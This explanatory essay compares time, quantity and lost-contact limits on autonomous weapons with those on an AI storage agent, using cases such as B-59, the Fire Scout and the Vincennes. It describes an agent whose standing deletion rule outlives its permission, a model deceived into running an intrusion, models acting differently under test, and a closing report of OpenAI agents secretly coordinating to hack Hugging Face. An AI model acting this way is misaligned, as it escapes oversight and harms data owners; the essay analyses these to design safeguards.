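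The two accounts differ on the equipment and, more importantly, on whether the drone had a connection. Scaleout names an Airolit S1 drone with no network connection, whereas InternetUA names a BAE Systems ALMA and reports a continuous connection. If the drone was connected, the pilot could have stopped the attack. The test would then show that the software can find and strike a target without help, but not how safe the drone is when nobody can intervene.

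The demonstration also did little to test whether a map goes out of date. The drone flew 5 kilometres at roughly 20 metres per second, which takes about four minutes in a straight line, and organizers can control who is on a test range. Over a village, the same kind of map might be accurate at launch and wrong an hour later.

The drone's own information goes out of date much faster than the map. When the drone loses sight of a target, it stores the target's last known position and the time and confidence of the last detection, then flies to that position while searching for the target again. Scaleout reports that its position estimates were accurate to within 1 to 2 metres. But a vehicle at 40 kilometres an hour covers 2 metres in less than a fifth of a second, and after 30 seconds it could be more than 300 metres away. Scaleout says the stored time and confidence provide a basis for deciding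 whether to continue the pursuit, but it doesn't specify how old a detection can be before the drone must give up.

Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, says in TechRadar's *‘Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity’* that targeting based on incomplete or outdated information is risky. He argues for local capability with clear bounds when central coordination is unavailable. He also says that batteries, weather and maintenance often limit how long a machine can operate alone more than its AI software does. Those physical limits are loosening. According to InternetUA, a battery-powered US Army drone flew for more than eight hours in the summer of 2026, beating the previous record by 50 minutes. As endurance grows, commanders have to put in writing the time limits that battery life used to set.

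### Keys that expire and counts that run out

The storage agent can keep working and deleting as long as somebody pays for the computing. It has no battery or single warhead to limit it, so the engineer has to set every limit on time and amount.

An administrator can limit how long an agent has access by giving it a scoped credential that expires. Once the expiry time has passed on the storage service's own clock, the service refuses the agent's requests. On Amazon's cloud, for instance, a common type of temporary key lasts an hour by default and 12 hours at most. Expiry works even if nobody notices a problem, and an administrator can also cancel a key early if somebody does.

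Choosing when the permission expires requires the same judgment as in the valley. If the engineer knows that his colleague abroad may start restoring a database at two in the morning, he can make the key expire at half past one. Even if he doesn't know this, a shorter permission makes a clash less likely.

Short permissions are inconvenient, so people may be tempted to renew them automatically. A program that gives the agent a new one-hour key every hour has in effect given it a permanent key. Renewal is useful only if something checks the facts again, for example by listing the folders that programs have opened since the last key was issued.

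The contents of an agent's area can also change while it works. The engineer may allow deletions only in *temp*, but at midnight another program may start saving invoices there. He can deal with this more easily than the officer can, by having the agent list the files in *temp* at six o'clock and delete only listed files that have not changed since.

To limit the amount, he can cap the number of steps the agent takes, the money it spends and the files it deletes. A cap on steps stops an agent that keeps repeating a failed command. A cap on spending stops one that rents a hundred computers to finish sooner. Neither protects the files, because one command can delete a folder of 10,000 files. The cap on deletions therefore has to be set in files rather than commands, and the storage service or a separate program should do the counting, so the limit still holds if the agent miscounts.

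Even a correct count gives every file the same weight, but one deleted file could be the last copy of the customer records. A tighter limit on irreversible actions would help.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its deletions, and that each deletion is independent of the others. The chance of at least one mistake in n deletions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the error rate. For 400 deletions, this gives 1 − 0.999^400, or 33%. For 4,000 it gives 98%. An agent that is right 999 times in a thousand will almost certainly delete something it shouldn't if it works for long enough. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5%, the engineer would have to stop it after 51 deletions.

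Assuming that errors are independent is a strong assumption for software. The same model judges every file, so if it misinterprets what "backup" means in this company, it will make that mistake every time. The next table compares three ways an agent making 4,000 deletions could average a 0.1% error rate. In the middle row, it judges 40 folders of 100 files each and gets each folder entirely right or entirely wrong.

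| How mistakes arise | Chance of at least one wrong deletion | Average loss when that happens | Average loss over many nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each file | 98% | About 4 files | 4 files |
| Separately for each folder | 3.9% | About 102 files | 4 files |
| Once for the whole job | 0.1% | 4,000 files | 4 files |

The average loss is the same in every row, but the size and timing of the losses differ greatly. If the agent's mistakes are independent, the engineer loses a few files nearly every night. If one misunderstanding affects the whole job, he would go an average of a thousand nights without a problem and then lose everything the agent touched. He could learn little about that risk from several months of good results.

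Lowering the cap from 4,000 deletions to 400 cuts the chance of at least one independent mistake from 98% to 33%. It doesn't change the chance that the agent has misunderstood the whole job, but if the agent has, it limits the loss to 400 files instead of 4,000. That limit is the more dependable benefit because the engineer can rely on it without knowing the error rate.

Checking a sample works better when mistakes are correlated. If an agent deletes 4,000 files and four deletions were wrong, an engineer who looks at ten random files has about a 1% chance of finding a mistake. If all 4,000 were wrong, he finds out at the first file. A sensible plan for a new job is to have a person check a small batch of the agent's deletions before raising the cap. Asking the same model to check its own work gives much less protection, because the checker may share the misunderstanding.

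Errors can also be correlated across agents. If a thousand companies use the same model with a cap of 400 deletions each, one shared mistake could destroy 400,000 files while every agent stayed within its limit. Similarly, the protocol allows ten of the 10,000 mines to remain live after 120 days, but a bad batch of batteries or timers could leave hundreds live in a single field.

### A process that outlives its permission

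Suppose the engineer gives the agent a key that expires at half past one, a budget of $20, and caps of 2,000 steps and 400 deletions. At one o'clock the agent notices that the storage service offers standing rules, which automatically delete files once they reach a certain age. It creates a rule for a large folder. This takes one step and costs almost nothing, and the agent itself has deleted no files. The key expires at half past one, but the service applies the rule every night from then on, and by the end of the week it has deleted 30,000 files.

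The agent has kept to every limit on time and amount. It may not have been trying to evade them, since a standing rule is a simple way to control a storage bill, and a human engineer might well have set one up too. The limits failed because they applied only to the agent's own requests, and the deletions were carried out by the rule it had left behind.

Mines present the same difficulty, because a ship can lay one and leave the area within minutes. Limiting how long the ship may stay would achieve nothing, so the Hague Convention put the one-hour limit on the mine. Under the corresponding rule for AI agents, anything an agent creates must expire no later than the agent's own permission, and deletions made by a standing rule must count toward the cap of the agent that wrote the rule.

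Developers can enforce this easily in some places. If the agent runs inside a virtual machine, shutting down the machine at half past one also stops every program the agent started there. The shutdown doesn't affect a rule stored with the cloud service, a message already sent to a supplier or a job running on another company's computers. For those, the engineer has to remove the agent's ability to create them, or put a program between the agent and the service that refuses any request without an end date. His written bounds already forbid new keys, scheduled jobs and other agents, but whether a standing rule counts as a scheduled job depends on the wording, and the key will allow standing rules unless he has excluded them by name. Stopping everything at once can also cause damage if the agent is halfway through moving a file.

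Some of what an agent creates is supposed to last. If the engineer had asked for a nightly backup, a backup job that disappeared at half past one would be useless. Amended Protocol II allows a similar exception for anti-personnel mines that troops lay by hand, which may lack self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms only if they are inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. For the backup job, this would mean letting it run past the deadline only after a named employee has read it and agreed to look after it.

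## What the machine does when contact is lost

Before its permission expires, the officer's munition or the engineer's agent may need an answer from someone it cannot reach. Its *lost-contact default* is what people have set it to do in that case.

| Default | Military example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A missile flies on to its target | Missing the attack would be worse than making one that nobody can call off |
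| Wait | A drone circles where it lost the signal | The link will probably return soon |
| Return | A drone flies back to base | The way home is safe and the mission can happen another day |
| Stop | A ground robot brakes and switches off its motors | The machine is harmless when it stands still |
| Destroy itself | A munition blows up over empty ground | Leaving it intact would endanger people or help the enemy |

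Lost links are routine, according to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010). Drones normally circle where they are, and operators almost always regain control soon. But circling burns fuel, so the crew also has to decide what the drone should do next, such as fly home after ten minutes. Stopping works for a wheeled robot but not for a helicopter, which would fall on whatever is below if it switched off its motor.

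Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US AI policy advocacy group, says the case for autonomy is strongest in operations without communications, because a weapon that depends on its operator "goes inert" when the link fails. It adds that the risk of unintended engagements is also highest when nobody can recall the weapon.

Some forces may now be choosing to operate drones without contact even when no enemy has cut the link. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a report that ten drones cut their own communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without human input in the final decision. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian defense industry figure, and little public evidence is available to verify it.

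### A signal to proceed or a signal to stop

A machine can be designed to act unless it receives a *signal to stop*, or to wait until it receives a *signal to proceed*. While the communications link works, a person can get the same result from either design. When the link fails, the machine acts under the first design but not under the second.

Let s be the probability that the officer would call off a strike if she could. Let H be the harm of a strike she would have stopped, and B the loss from missing one she would have allowed. With the link down, carrying on has an expected cost of sH and holding back has an expected cost of (1 − s)B. Holding back is therefore better when

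s > B / (B + H)

This has the same form as the threshold for the white van. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as missing a radar, the munition should hold back when there is more than a 10% chance that she would have called off the strike.

The formula does not include the reliability of the link. A poor link makes the default matter more often, but doesn't change which default is better, as long as the link fails for reasons unrelated to the strike. Often the reasons are related. A munition that has strayed behind a ridge loses its signal because it is off course, which is also a reason to call off the strike. And an enemy who knows that the munition holds back when it loses contact can easily disarm it by jamming the link.

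The US Air Force chose to have its nuclear bombers turn back unless they received a signal to proceed. In 1958 its chief of staff worried that a Soviet attack might destroy the bombers on alert before they got off the ground. The State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* records his reasons: early warning was marginal, decisions took too long, and there was no authority to launch the alert force. His remedy, called "Fail Safe", was to launch the bombers with "positive assurance" that they would not continue to their targets unless specifically instructed. The Air Force could then launch on an uncertain warning, because a false alarm need not end in an attack.

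The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes how this worked in an exercise called Head Start. From September to December 1958, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew continuously from Maine on a route over Canada and Greenland. Headquarters sent the crews frequent radio messages that needed no answer but let them check that their radios worked. A different type of message would have committed them to combat. A crew whose radio had failed would not attack, so safety did not depend on anyone noticing the fault.

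Requiring crews to wait for an order shifts the danger to false orders, so crews had to confirm that an order was genuine before acting on it. It also means that an enemy could prevent retaliation by destroying everyone able to send the order.

Britain deals with that weakness through *letters of last resort*. Each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the four British submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and each letter stays sealed in a safe on board. A commander opens it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government at home. Prime ministers are widely believed to consider four instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, join an ally's forces, or use your own judgment. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public doesn't learn which instruction they contained.

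A letter of last resort is a pre-authorized instruction for a situation in which nobody can give a new one. Silence alone doesn't bring it into force, since a broken aerial can also cause silence. The submarine's commander has to look for other evidence, reportedly including whether BBC radio is still broadcasting. Keeping the letter's contents secret helps deter an enemy, who cannot count on it to forbid retaliation. An engineer overseeing an AI agent has no such reason for secrecy, and his colleagues are safer if they know what the agent will do when he doesn't answer.

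### Out of contact aboard B-59

The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had much less evidence about what silence meant. It was one of four diesel submarines that left for Cuba on October 1, 1962, each with one nuclear torpedo. Their default without contact is unclear because the sources disagree. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedoes if the Americans attacked and pierced the hull. Arms Control Wonk (2010), a blog on nuclear policy, reports that the officers were supposed to check with Moscow first, but three on B-59 privately agreed to decide for themselves if they couldn't.

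On October 24 the US Navy issued a procedure for making submarines surface, which included dropping "four or five harmless explosive sound signals". The State Department sent it to the Soviet Foreign Ministry. The submarine commanders later said they never received it, but Peace News, a British pacifist newspaper, writes that B-59 received it before diving on October 25. Even a crew that knew the procedure would have had trouble telling a practice depth charge from a real one.

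American ships surrounded B-59 on October 27. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on board, describes the next few hours in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, most compartments had reached 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo. He could not reach the General Staff in Moscow, and Orlov remembers him shouting that war might already have started above them. Savitsky then consulted the deputy political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

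Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after B-59 surfaced. The National Security Archive (2022) draws on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, and on two of B-59's officers. American aircraft flew low over the submarine with searchlights on and guns firing. Savitsky thought he was under attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling and called Savitsky back. In this account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

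Neither Orlov nor the three men behind the second version witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but when he spoke publicly about that night in 1997, he avoided the question of nuclear use. He said only that a commander in that position could have dived by instinct and taken the gunfire for an attack. The commanders' draft report of December 1962 left the incident out.

The two versions may both be true. Peace News, relying on the historian Serhii Plokhy's *Nuclear Folly*, writes that B-59's officers agree that Savitsky gave an order underwater and withdrew it, and that a second order followed on the surface. In its account, he reached the control room to give the second order and the crew closed the torpedo tube doors afterwards, which would put B-59 closer to firing than the Archive's account does. The National Interest's *En Route to Cuba, a Russian Submarine Almost Destroyed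 the World* reports a more skeptical view, that the warhead needed preparation and the order may have been a brief loss of temper.

In every version, Savitsky feared that war had begun and could not ask Moscow. If his instructions did require a pierced hull, he had no authority to fire, because none of these accounts describes one. A crew can check for a pierced hull by looking for water, so that condition requires less guesswork than "if attacked", but it works only if the captain remembers it after four hours in that heat. In the version where the submarine was on the surface, Arkhipov read a flashing light nearby and learned that the Americans were not attacking, which Moscow could not tell him.

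### A default that failed to run

On August 2, 2010, operators at a naval air station in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. The helicopter was supposed to return to base if it lost contact. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that it instead flew about 20 miles the wrong way and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman said in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* that it was still about 40 miles from the city. The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter.

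The Navy blamed a software anomaly. The Register, citing the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, adds that a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine. The command canceled the routine, and the helicopter continued on its course.

If that is right, the software treated one message as proof that contact had returned. A safer design would cancel the return flight only after the link had worked continuously for a set time, such as 30 seconds, and would restart the return if the link dropped again. Engineers would also have to test messages that arrive just before the routine starts, just after, and partway through. The MQ-8B fleet had flown more than 1,000 hours by then, but flying with a working link does little to test the lost-link routine.

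One part of the emergency plan did work. The helicopter's transponder, which identifies it to air traffic controllers, broadcast a code for lost communications, so the controllers had a warning that didn't depend on the broken link.

The Register describes another failed default, in which an MQ-9 Reaper over Afghanistan did not follow its safety routine after its operators lost control. A crewed American fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. Fern et al., in a NASA paper on drones in civilian airspace, point out that lost-link procedures varied widely between aircraft and missions, with no common standard. An air traffic controller who sees a lost-communications code may not know whether that drone will circle, climb or turn for home.

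### Permission from outside the machine

In a June 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who researches authority over autonomous systems, proposed that weapons should need a signal to proceed before taking serious actions. He argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, it has in practice acted without authority.

In his design, a mechanism outside the AI system, ideally anchored in hardware the system doesn't control, decides whether an action may go ahead. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits a limited time for permission and aborts if none arrives. The rules get stricter as the target gets more sensitive. A drone might move or collect more sensor data on its own, but a loitering munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.

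The case for an outside mechanism rests partly on a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. Attackers persuaded a model that it was running an authorized defensive exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion against about thirty organizations. A separate program that checks permissions cannot be persuaded in this way, but it can still receive false information. If it uses the munition's own camera to detect whether a clinic is nearby, any error in the camera's images can also make the check fail. A map of protected sites, loaded before launch, would give it an independent source.

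Oktenli also warns that a series of steps can cause harm even when each one looks harmless, but his design handles this problem less well. Sorting actions by the sensitivity of their targets doesn't show when forty minor actions add up to a major one. The outside mechanism would have to track the whole sequence, and he doesn't explain how it would do so.

In the jammed valley, his rule for grave targets amounts to a ban on striking them. The munition finds a radar beside a clinic, pauses, receives no reply and aborts. An enemy who knew the rule could protect a radar by parking it near a clinic and jamming the link. Commanders may well accept that drawback near a clinic, but it grows quickly if they extend the rule to every target.

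### Five seconds, and when waiting kills

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and some defensive systems would be exempt.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* cites studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal picture of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. The paper also cites research on identifying friend and foe in combat, which found that position updates about ten seconds late made identification markedly worse.

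The group acknowledges that the drivers are a loose comparison. A driver looks up at a road, while a weapons operator may have to work out whether a radio signal comes from the ship in a satellite picture. The group also notes that a Patriot missile crew in the Iraq war had just under ten seconds and still shot down a friendly Tornado jet. It presents five seconds as a minimum that makes judgment possible but doesn't guarantee it.

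The rule's effect depends on what the weapon does if the operator sends no signal. If it fires, the five seconds only give her a chance to stop it, which is useless under jamming. If it holds fire, the rule requires a signal to proceed, much like Oktenli's. The group says its rule would turn fully autonomous functions into semi-autonomous ones, which suggests that the weapon would hold fire, but a statute would have to say so explicitly. A slow link also uses up part of the time. If pictures take one second to reach the operator and her command takes another to get back, she has three seconds to think.

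Some weapons are useless if they fire late. A rocket-propelled grenade flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a tank crew that had to wait that long would be dead before its defenses fired. The group therefore exempts Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming grenades and missiles within milliseconds. It also exempts the systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs headed for a base.

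Systems that defend bases against rockets are the clearest objection to treating inaction as the safe default. If jamming cuts them off from a distant supervisor and they switch off, the next rocket may land on a barracks. Continuing to operate is the better default for them because, in the formula, s is tiny (a supervisor would hardly ever call off a shot at an incoming rocket) and B is the lives of the people underneath.

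People can choose a separate default for each kind of action, which is also the most useful part of Oktenli's proposal. For example, the same defenses might be able to fire at aircraft, some of which will be friendly. With the link down, they could keep shooting at rockets but hold fire against aircraft until a supervisor returned.

### When the engineer doesn't answer

Suppose the storage agent reaches the "old backup" folder an hour before its key expires and messages the engineer, who is asleep and therefore effectively out of contact.

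If the agent continues, it deletes the folder, and the engineer has 30 days to notice. If it stops, it abandons thousands of harmless deletions because of one doubtful folder. If it returns, it restores everything it has deleted that night. That makes sense only if the doubt affects the earlier deletions too, for instance because the agent now suspects it has misunderstood what the company calls a backup. The closest equivalent to self-destruction is cancelling the key and shutting down the virtual machine, which is a good response if an intruder has taken over the agent but too drastic for an unanswered question.

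Waiting is a better option here than it usually is for a drone, which has to put its whole mission on hold and use up fuel while it circles. The agent can set the folder aside, continue with files that raise no doubts, and put the question at the top of its morning summary.

The formula shows how little caution costs. Suppose keeping the folder costs $2 a night, and permanently losing the only copy of the customer records would cost $200,000. For one night, the agent should hold back if there is more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance that the engineer would say no. If nobody answered for a thousand nights, the cost of keeping the folder would reach $2,000 and the threshold would rise to about 1%. So the agent should wait, but somebody should eventually have to decide.

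A fault like the Fire Scout's could also occur in an office. If the engineer's email account sends an automatic out-of-office reply, a program that counts any reply as contact would stop waiting. He might also wake up and type "yes" to an earlier question about a different folder. An approval should therefore name the action it covers and lapse if the folder has changed since the agent asked.

The engineer also has to be able to stop the agent when the network between them fails. A stop command may never reach the agent, so he can instead give it keys that expire after five minutes and have a control program issue new ones. To stop the agent, the control program stops issuing keys, and a broken connection has the same effect within five minutes. The agent therefore needs a regular signal to continue, though this method has the usual weakness of automatic renewal.

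### Safe places to stop

*Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026), a technical paper on when AI systems may act, sets out a stricter rule. Systems usually continue unless they detect an error, but under this rule a system halts if it cannot establish from current conditions that it has authority. The paper calls this conservative default the only safe option for high-stakes systems. That is persuasive for an action that hasn't started, but much less so for one that is half finished.

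Suppose the agent is moving 1,000 invoices to cheaper storage. The billing program finds invoices through an index, which the agent plans to update at the end. A stop command arrives after 600 invoices. If the agent stops at once, the billing program will look for those 600 in the old place and won't find them. If it moves the other 400 and updates the index, the billing program will find all 1,000. Finishing is therefore better even if the engineer never wanted the invoices moved, since he can still reverse the move in the morning.

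But an agent that is permanently deleting invoices or emailing them to customers should stop immediately when it loses contact, even if that leaves the work in a messy state, because each further step does harm that nobody can undo.

Moving machines have the same difficulty because they cannot stop instantly. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of ways to check a robot's actions before it carries them out, uses a warehouse robot as an example. A separate checker should block or change a movement when

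d − ε < d_stop(v)

where d is the robot's estimated distance from an obstacle, ε is the uncertainty in that estimate, and d_stop(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v. If the obstacle seems to be 2.3 metres away, give or take 0.5, and the robot needs 2 metres to stop, it has to brake now, even though it probably has room to spare. The review also asks what action should replace one that the checker refuses, since a refusal by itself doesn't tell a moving robot what to do.

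For an agent, a safe stopping point is a state in which every program still works and nothing needs repair. The bombers also had one, since a crew circling outside Soviet territory could still go home. The stopping distance is the work left before the agent reaches the next safe stopping point, and the engineer can shorten it by dividing the job into batches. Suppose each invoice takes 0.2 seconds to move and each index update takes 5 seconds.

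| Invoices per batch | Longest wait for a safe stopping point | Time for the whole job |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 205 seconds | 205 seconds |
| 50 | 15 seconds | 300 seconds |
| 10 | 7 seconds | 700 seconds |

Batches of 50 make the job take about 50% longer, but they keep the agent within 15 seconds of a safe place to stop. If its key expires at 1:30, the agent should not start a batch after 1:29:45. Otherwise the storage service may refuse its requests partway through a batch, and the expiry would then cause damage even though it is meant to prevent it.

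Changing the order of the steps can work even better. If the agent copies all the invoices, then updates the index, and deletes the originals last, the billing program can find every invoice while the agent copies and deletes. An interruption leaves some duplicate files, which cost a little money. This order requires room for two copies, and the index update still has to happen completely or not at all.

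The engineer therefore needs two commands. One tells the agent to finish its current batch and stop. The other revokes the agent's key immediately, if the agent is doing irreversible harm or has ignored the first command. Without its key the agent cannot clean up, so he also needs a separate program whose own key allows it only to complete or reverse the unfinished batch.

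## Records kept for later review

A program that reverses an unfinished batch needs a list of the invoices the agent has already moved. The engineer needs a list too, because if the "old backup" folder is missing on Monday, he will want to know whether the agent, a colleague, or a standing rule written last year deleted it. The officer will have similar questions if her munition hits a clinic.

A log prevents nothing on the night itself. It helps only if someone reads it afterwards and changes something.

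### What a log has to contain

To reconstruct a decision, a reviewer needs to know what information the machine had, what condition it was in, what it was allowed to do, what it did and what happened next.

| Entry | Officer's munition | Engineer's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images and radio signals it received | File lists and contents it read |
| State of the system | Software version, position, fuel, whether the link worked | Model version, instructions, record of earlier steps |
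| Permission in force | Boundary, target library and time limit as loaded | The key it used, what the key opened, when it expired |
| Action | Dive at one particular object | Delete one particular file |
| Result | What it hit | The storage service's reply, and any program that failed later |

The record has to include the raw inputs. If the munition records only "radar vehicle, 94%", the reviewer learns what the software concluded but cannot check it. With the image, the reviewer could see, for example, that the vehicle was an ambulance with an aerial on its roof.

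People easily forget to record the permission because everyone involved knows it at the time. Six months later, after the engineer has rewritten the bounds twice, a reviewer can't tell whether a deletion was allowed when it happened. Entries also need times from a shared clock and a consistent name for each object.

With all of this, a reviewer can rerun the decision and change one thing at a time, for instance by removing the aerial from the image. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun may produce a different result. The log therefore has to include the model's original output, and the reviewer has to rerun the decision many times to learn how often the model makes the same choice. The reviewer can't rerun the decision if the developer has withdrawn the model.

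### Correction, blame and wider authority

People read logs for three purposes, and each requires different evidence. An engineer correcting the system looks for a cause he can remove. Near misses are as useful to him as accidents, and he may not care who was on duty.

Someone assigning blame has to establish what each person knew and when, and needs proof that nobody has altered the record. The people who might be blamed often control the log, and they have a reason to record little in it.

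Deciding whether to extend a machine's authority requires an error rate, and therefore a record of the uneventful nights as well as the bad ones. Suppose the engineer checks n deletions and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate p that would still give him such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which makes p roughly 3/n. After 4,000 clean deletions he can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.075%. But if the agent gets whole folders right or wrong, and the files came from 40 folders, he has only 40 independent results and the limit is about 7%. The same log could justify raising the agent's cap under one assumption and not under the other. Clean results from a trial are weaker still if the model may have suspected that it was a trial.

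### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". How far designers must go depends on how much harm an unintended engagement could do. After a weapon's first operational tests, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides what data the services must keep collecting and sets standards for collecting data once the weapon is in use.

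These rules mainly help people correct problems. The directive doesn't specify what a log must contain or how long it must be kept, and it doesn't require the log to survive the loss of the weapon. Monthly totals of flights and faults might reveal a deteriorating sensor without letting anyone reconstruct an individual strike, so a great deal depends on the director's standards.

The European Union's AI Act is more explicit, although it excludes systems used only for military purposes. It requires "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These requirements were due to take effect on August 2,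 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The storage agent would probably not count as high-risk. If it did, a six-month retention period for its logs could still be too short. A company that discovers a missing tax record during an audit the following year might find that the log of the deletion is gone too.

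### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On the morning of July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired on an airliner while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship had the Aegis air-defense system, but its crew decided to fire. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes how the crew reached that decision.

Iran Air Flight 655, a half-hour flight to Dubai, took off at 9:47, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Vincennes picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and an operator attributed it to the airliner. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because it was late and Dubai was in a different time zone. The ship sent ten radio warnings and got no reply, but it sent none on the air traffic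 control frequencies, which the pilot was using for much of the flight.

When the aircraft was less than 15 miles away, a crewman who relayed radar information began reporting that it was descending. He repeated this over the ship's internal circuit, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer in charge of air defense did not check his own screen before passing the reports to the captain, Will Rogers. Rogers gave the order to fire about seven minutes after the ship first detected the aircraft. Two missiles hit it, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

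The ship's computers recorded the whole engagement on tape. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes how the Navy had the tapes carried by hand to a laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, under a documented chain of custody. Specialists there used the tapes to build a timeline in minutes and seconds and to reconstruct what operators had done at their consoles. They then compared this reconstruction with what the crew remembered.

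The tapes showed that the airliner had been climbing and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. The radar had measured its altitude correctly, and the crewman's own screen would have displayed a steadily rising figure. The military signal had appeared only once, in the first minutes. After the engagement, the Vincennes wrongly reported to its headquarters that the aircraft had been diving toward the ship. The radar of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had also tracked a gradual climb.

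The investigators could not tell from the tapes why a crewman would report the opposite of what was on his screen. They called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, whose report raised the possibility of "scenario fulfillment," in which the crewman was sure that a fighter was attacking and took in only what fitted that belief. Cox gives a different explanation for what the captain was told. Aegis gives every aircraft a track number, and during the engagement the computer changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, the one that Sides was using. It then gave 4474 to an American jet that was descending toward its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending, which was true of the American jet but not of the airliner.

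These explanations call for different fixes. If stress distorted what the crewman saw, the Navy should change its training and staffing. If the number misled the crew, the Navy should stop the computer from reusing numbers so soon.

Two senior officers also read the same timeline and disagreed about whether the error had mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* quotes his reasoning that the report came after Rogers had received permission to fire and only 20 to 30 seconds before he fired. The tapes showed the order of events but not how much weight Rogers gave each one. He testified that the descent was one piece of information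 among many.

Some of the evidence was never aboard the Vincennes. The airliner's flight recorder might have helped show whether the pilot heard the warnings, but the investigators had to request it from Iran through diplomatic channels and did not have it. The captain of the Sides had concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but he assumed the Vincennes had better information and told nobody.

The Pentagon used the investigation for all three purposes. To correct the system, Crowe recommended that the large screens in front of the captain show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, because they could not display altitude in real time. To assign blame, Crist gave the air-defense officer a letter of censure for failing to check the reports, but Crowe objected and the secretary of defense had it withdrawn. On the question of authority, Crowe supported keeping an Aegis cruiser in the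 region as long as Iran's Silkworm missiles threatened shipping there, a reason that did not depend on the tapes.

The public had to judge all this from a censored version. According to Cox, the Pentagon at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters.

The laboratory examined the tapes after 290 people had died. Before Rogers fired, the air-defense officer could have read the correct altitude by glancing at his console.

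### When the log is destroyed with the drone

The Vincennes survived with its tapes, but a loitering munition that strikes its target destroys any log it carries. The makers can recover a complete log from a munition that finds nothing and lands, but reviewers have the least need to examine that kind of flight.

Losses can also make a drone look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 drones fly and 10 of them malfunction. Eight of those 10 never return, and enemy fire brings down 9 of the other 90. The base recovers 83 logs, two of them from malfunctioning drones, so the malfunction rate appears to be 2.4% when it is actually 10%. A commander who relied on the recovered logs to decide whether to give the drones more freedom would be badly misled.

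The munition could transmit its log as it flies, if it has a link. If it wrote 100 bytes about each image and examined 30 images a second, the rate at which Scaleout's software works, nine hours of searching would produce 97 megabytes. Sending that over a weak link carrying 1,000 bytes a second would take 27 hours. The munition could send a 1,000-byte summary of its last decision in a second, but only if jamming lets up at the right moment. The summary would also contain only what the designers chose to include, and sending it might reveal the munition's position.

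A second drone could film the strike from a distance, which would at least record the result. A strong recorder might survive the explosion, but it would add weight and land among the enemy. Encryption could stop the enemy from reading the recording, but the drone's owner still wouldn't have it.

An AI agent can avoid most of this because it usually has a good connection and can send each log entry to another computer as it works. The engineer still has to set up this transfer. If he shuts down the virtual machine at half past one to stop everything the agent started there, he may erase any log stored on it.

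### Twelve hundred agents at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Some of these found a way to leave messages for one another, and over several days a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so everything people now know about what the agents did had to come from records.

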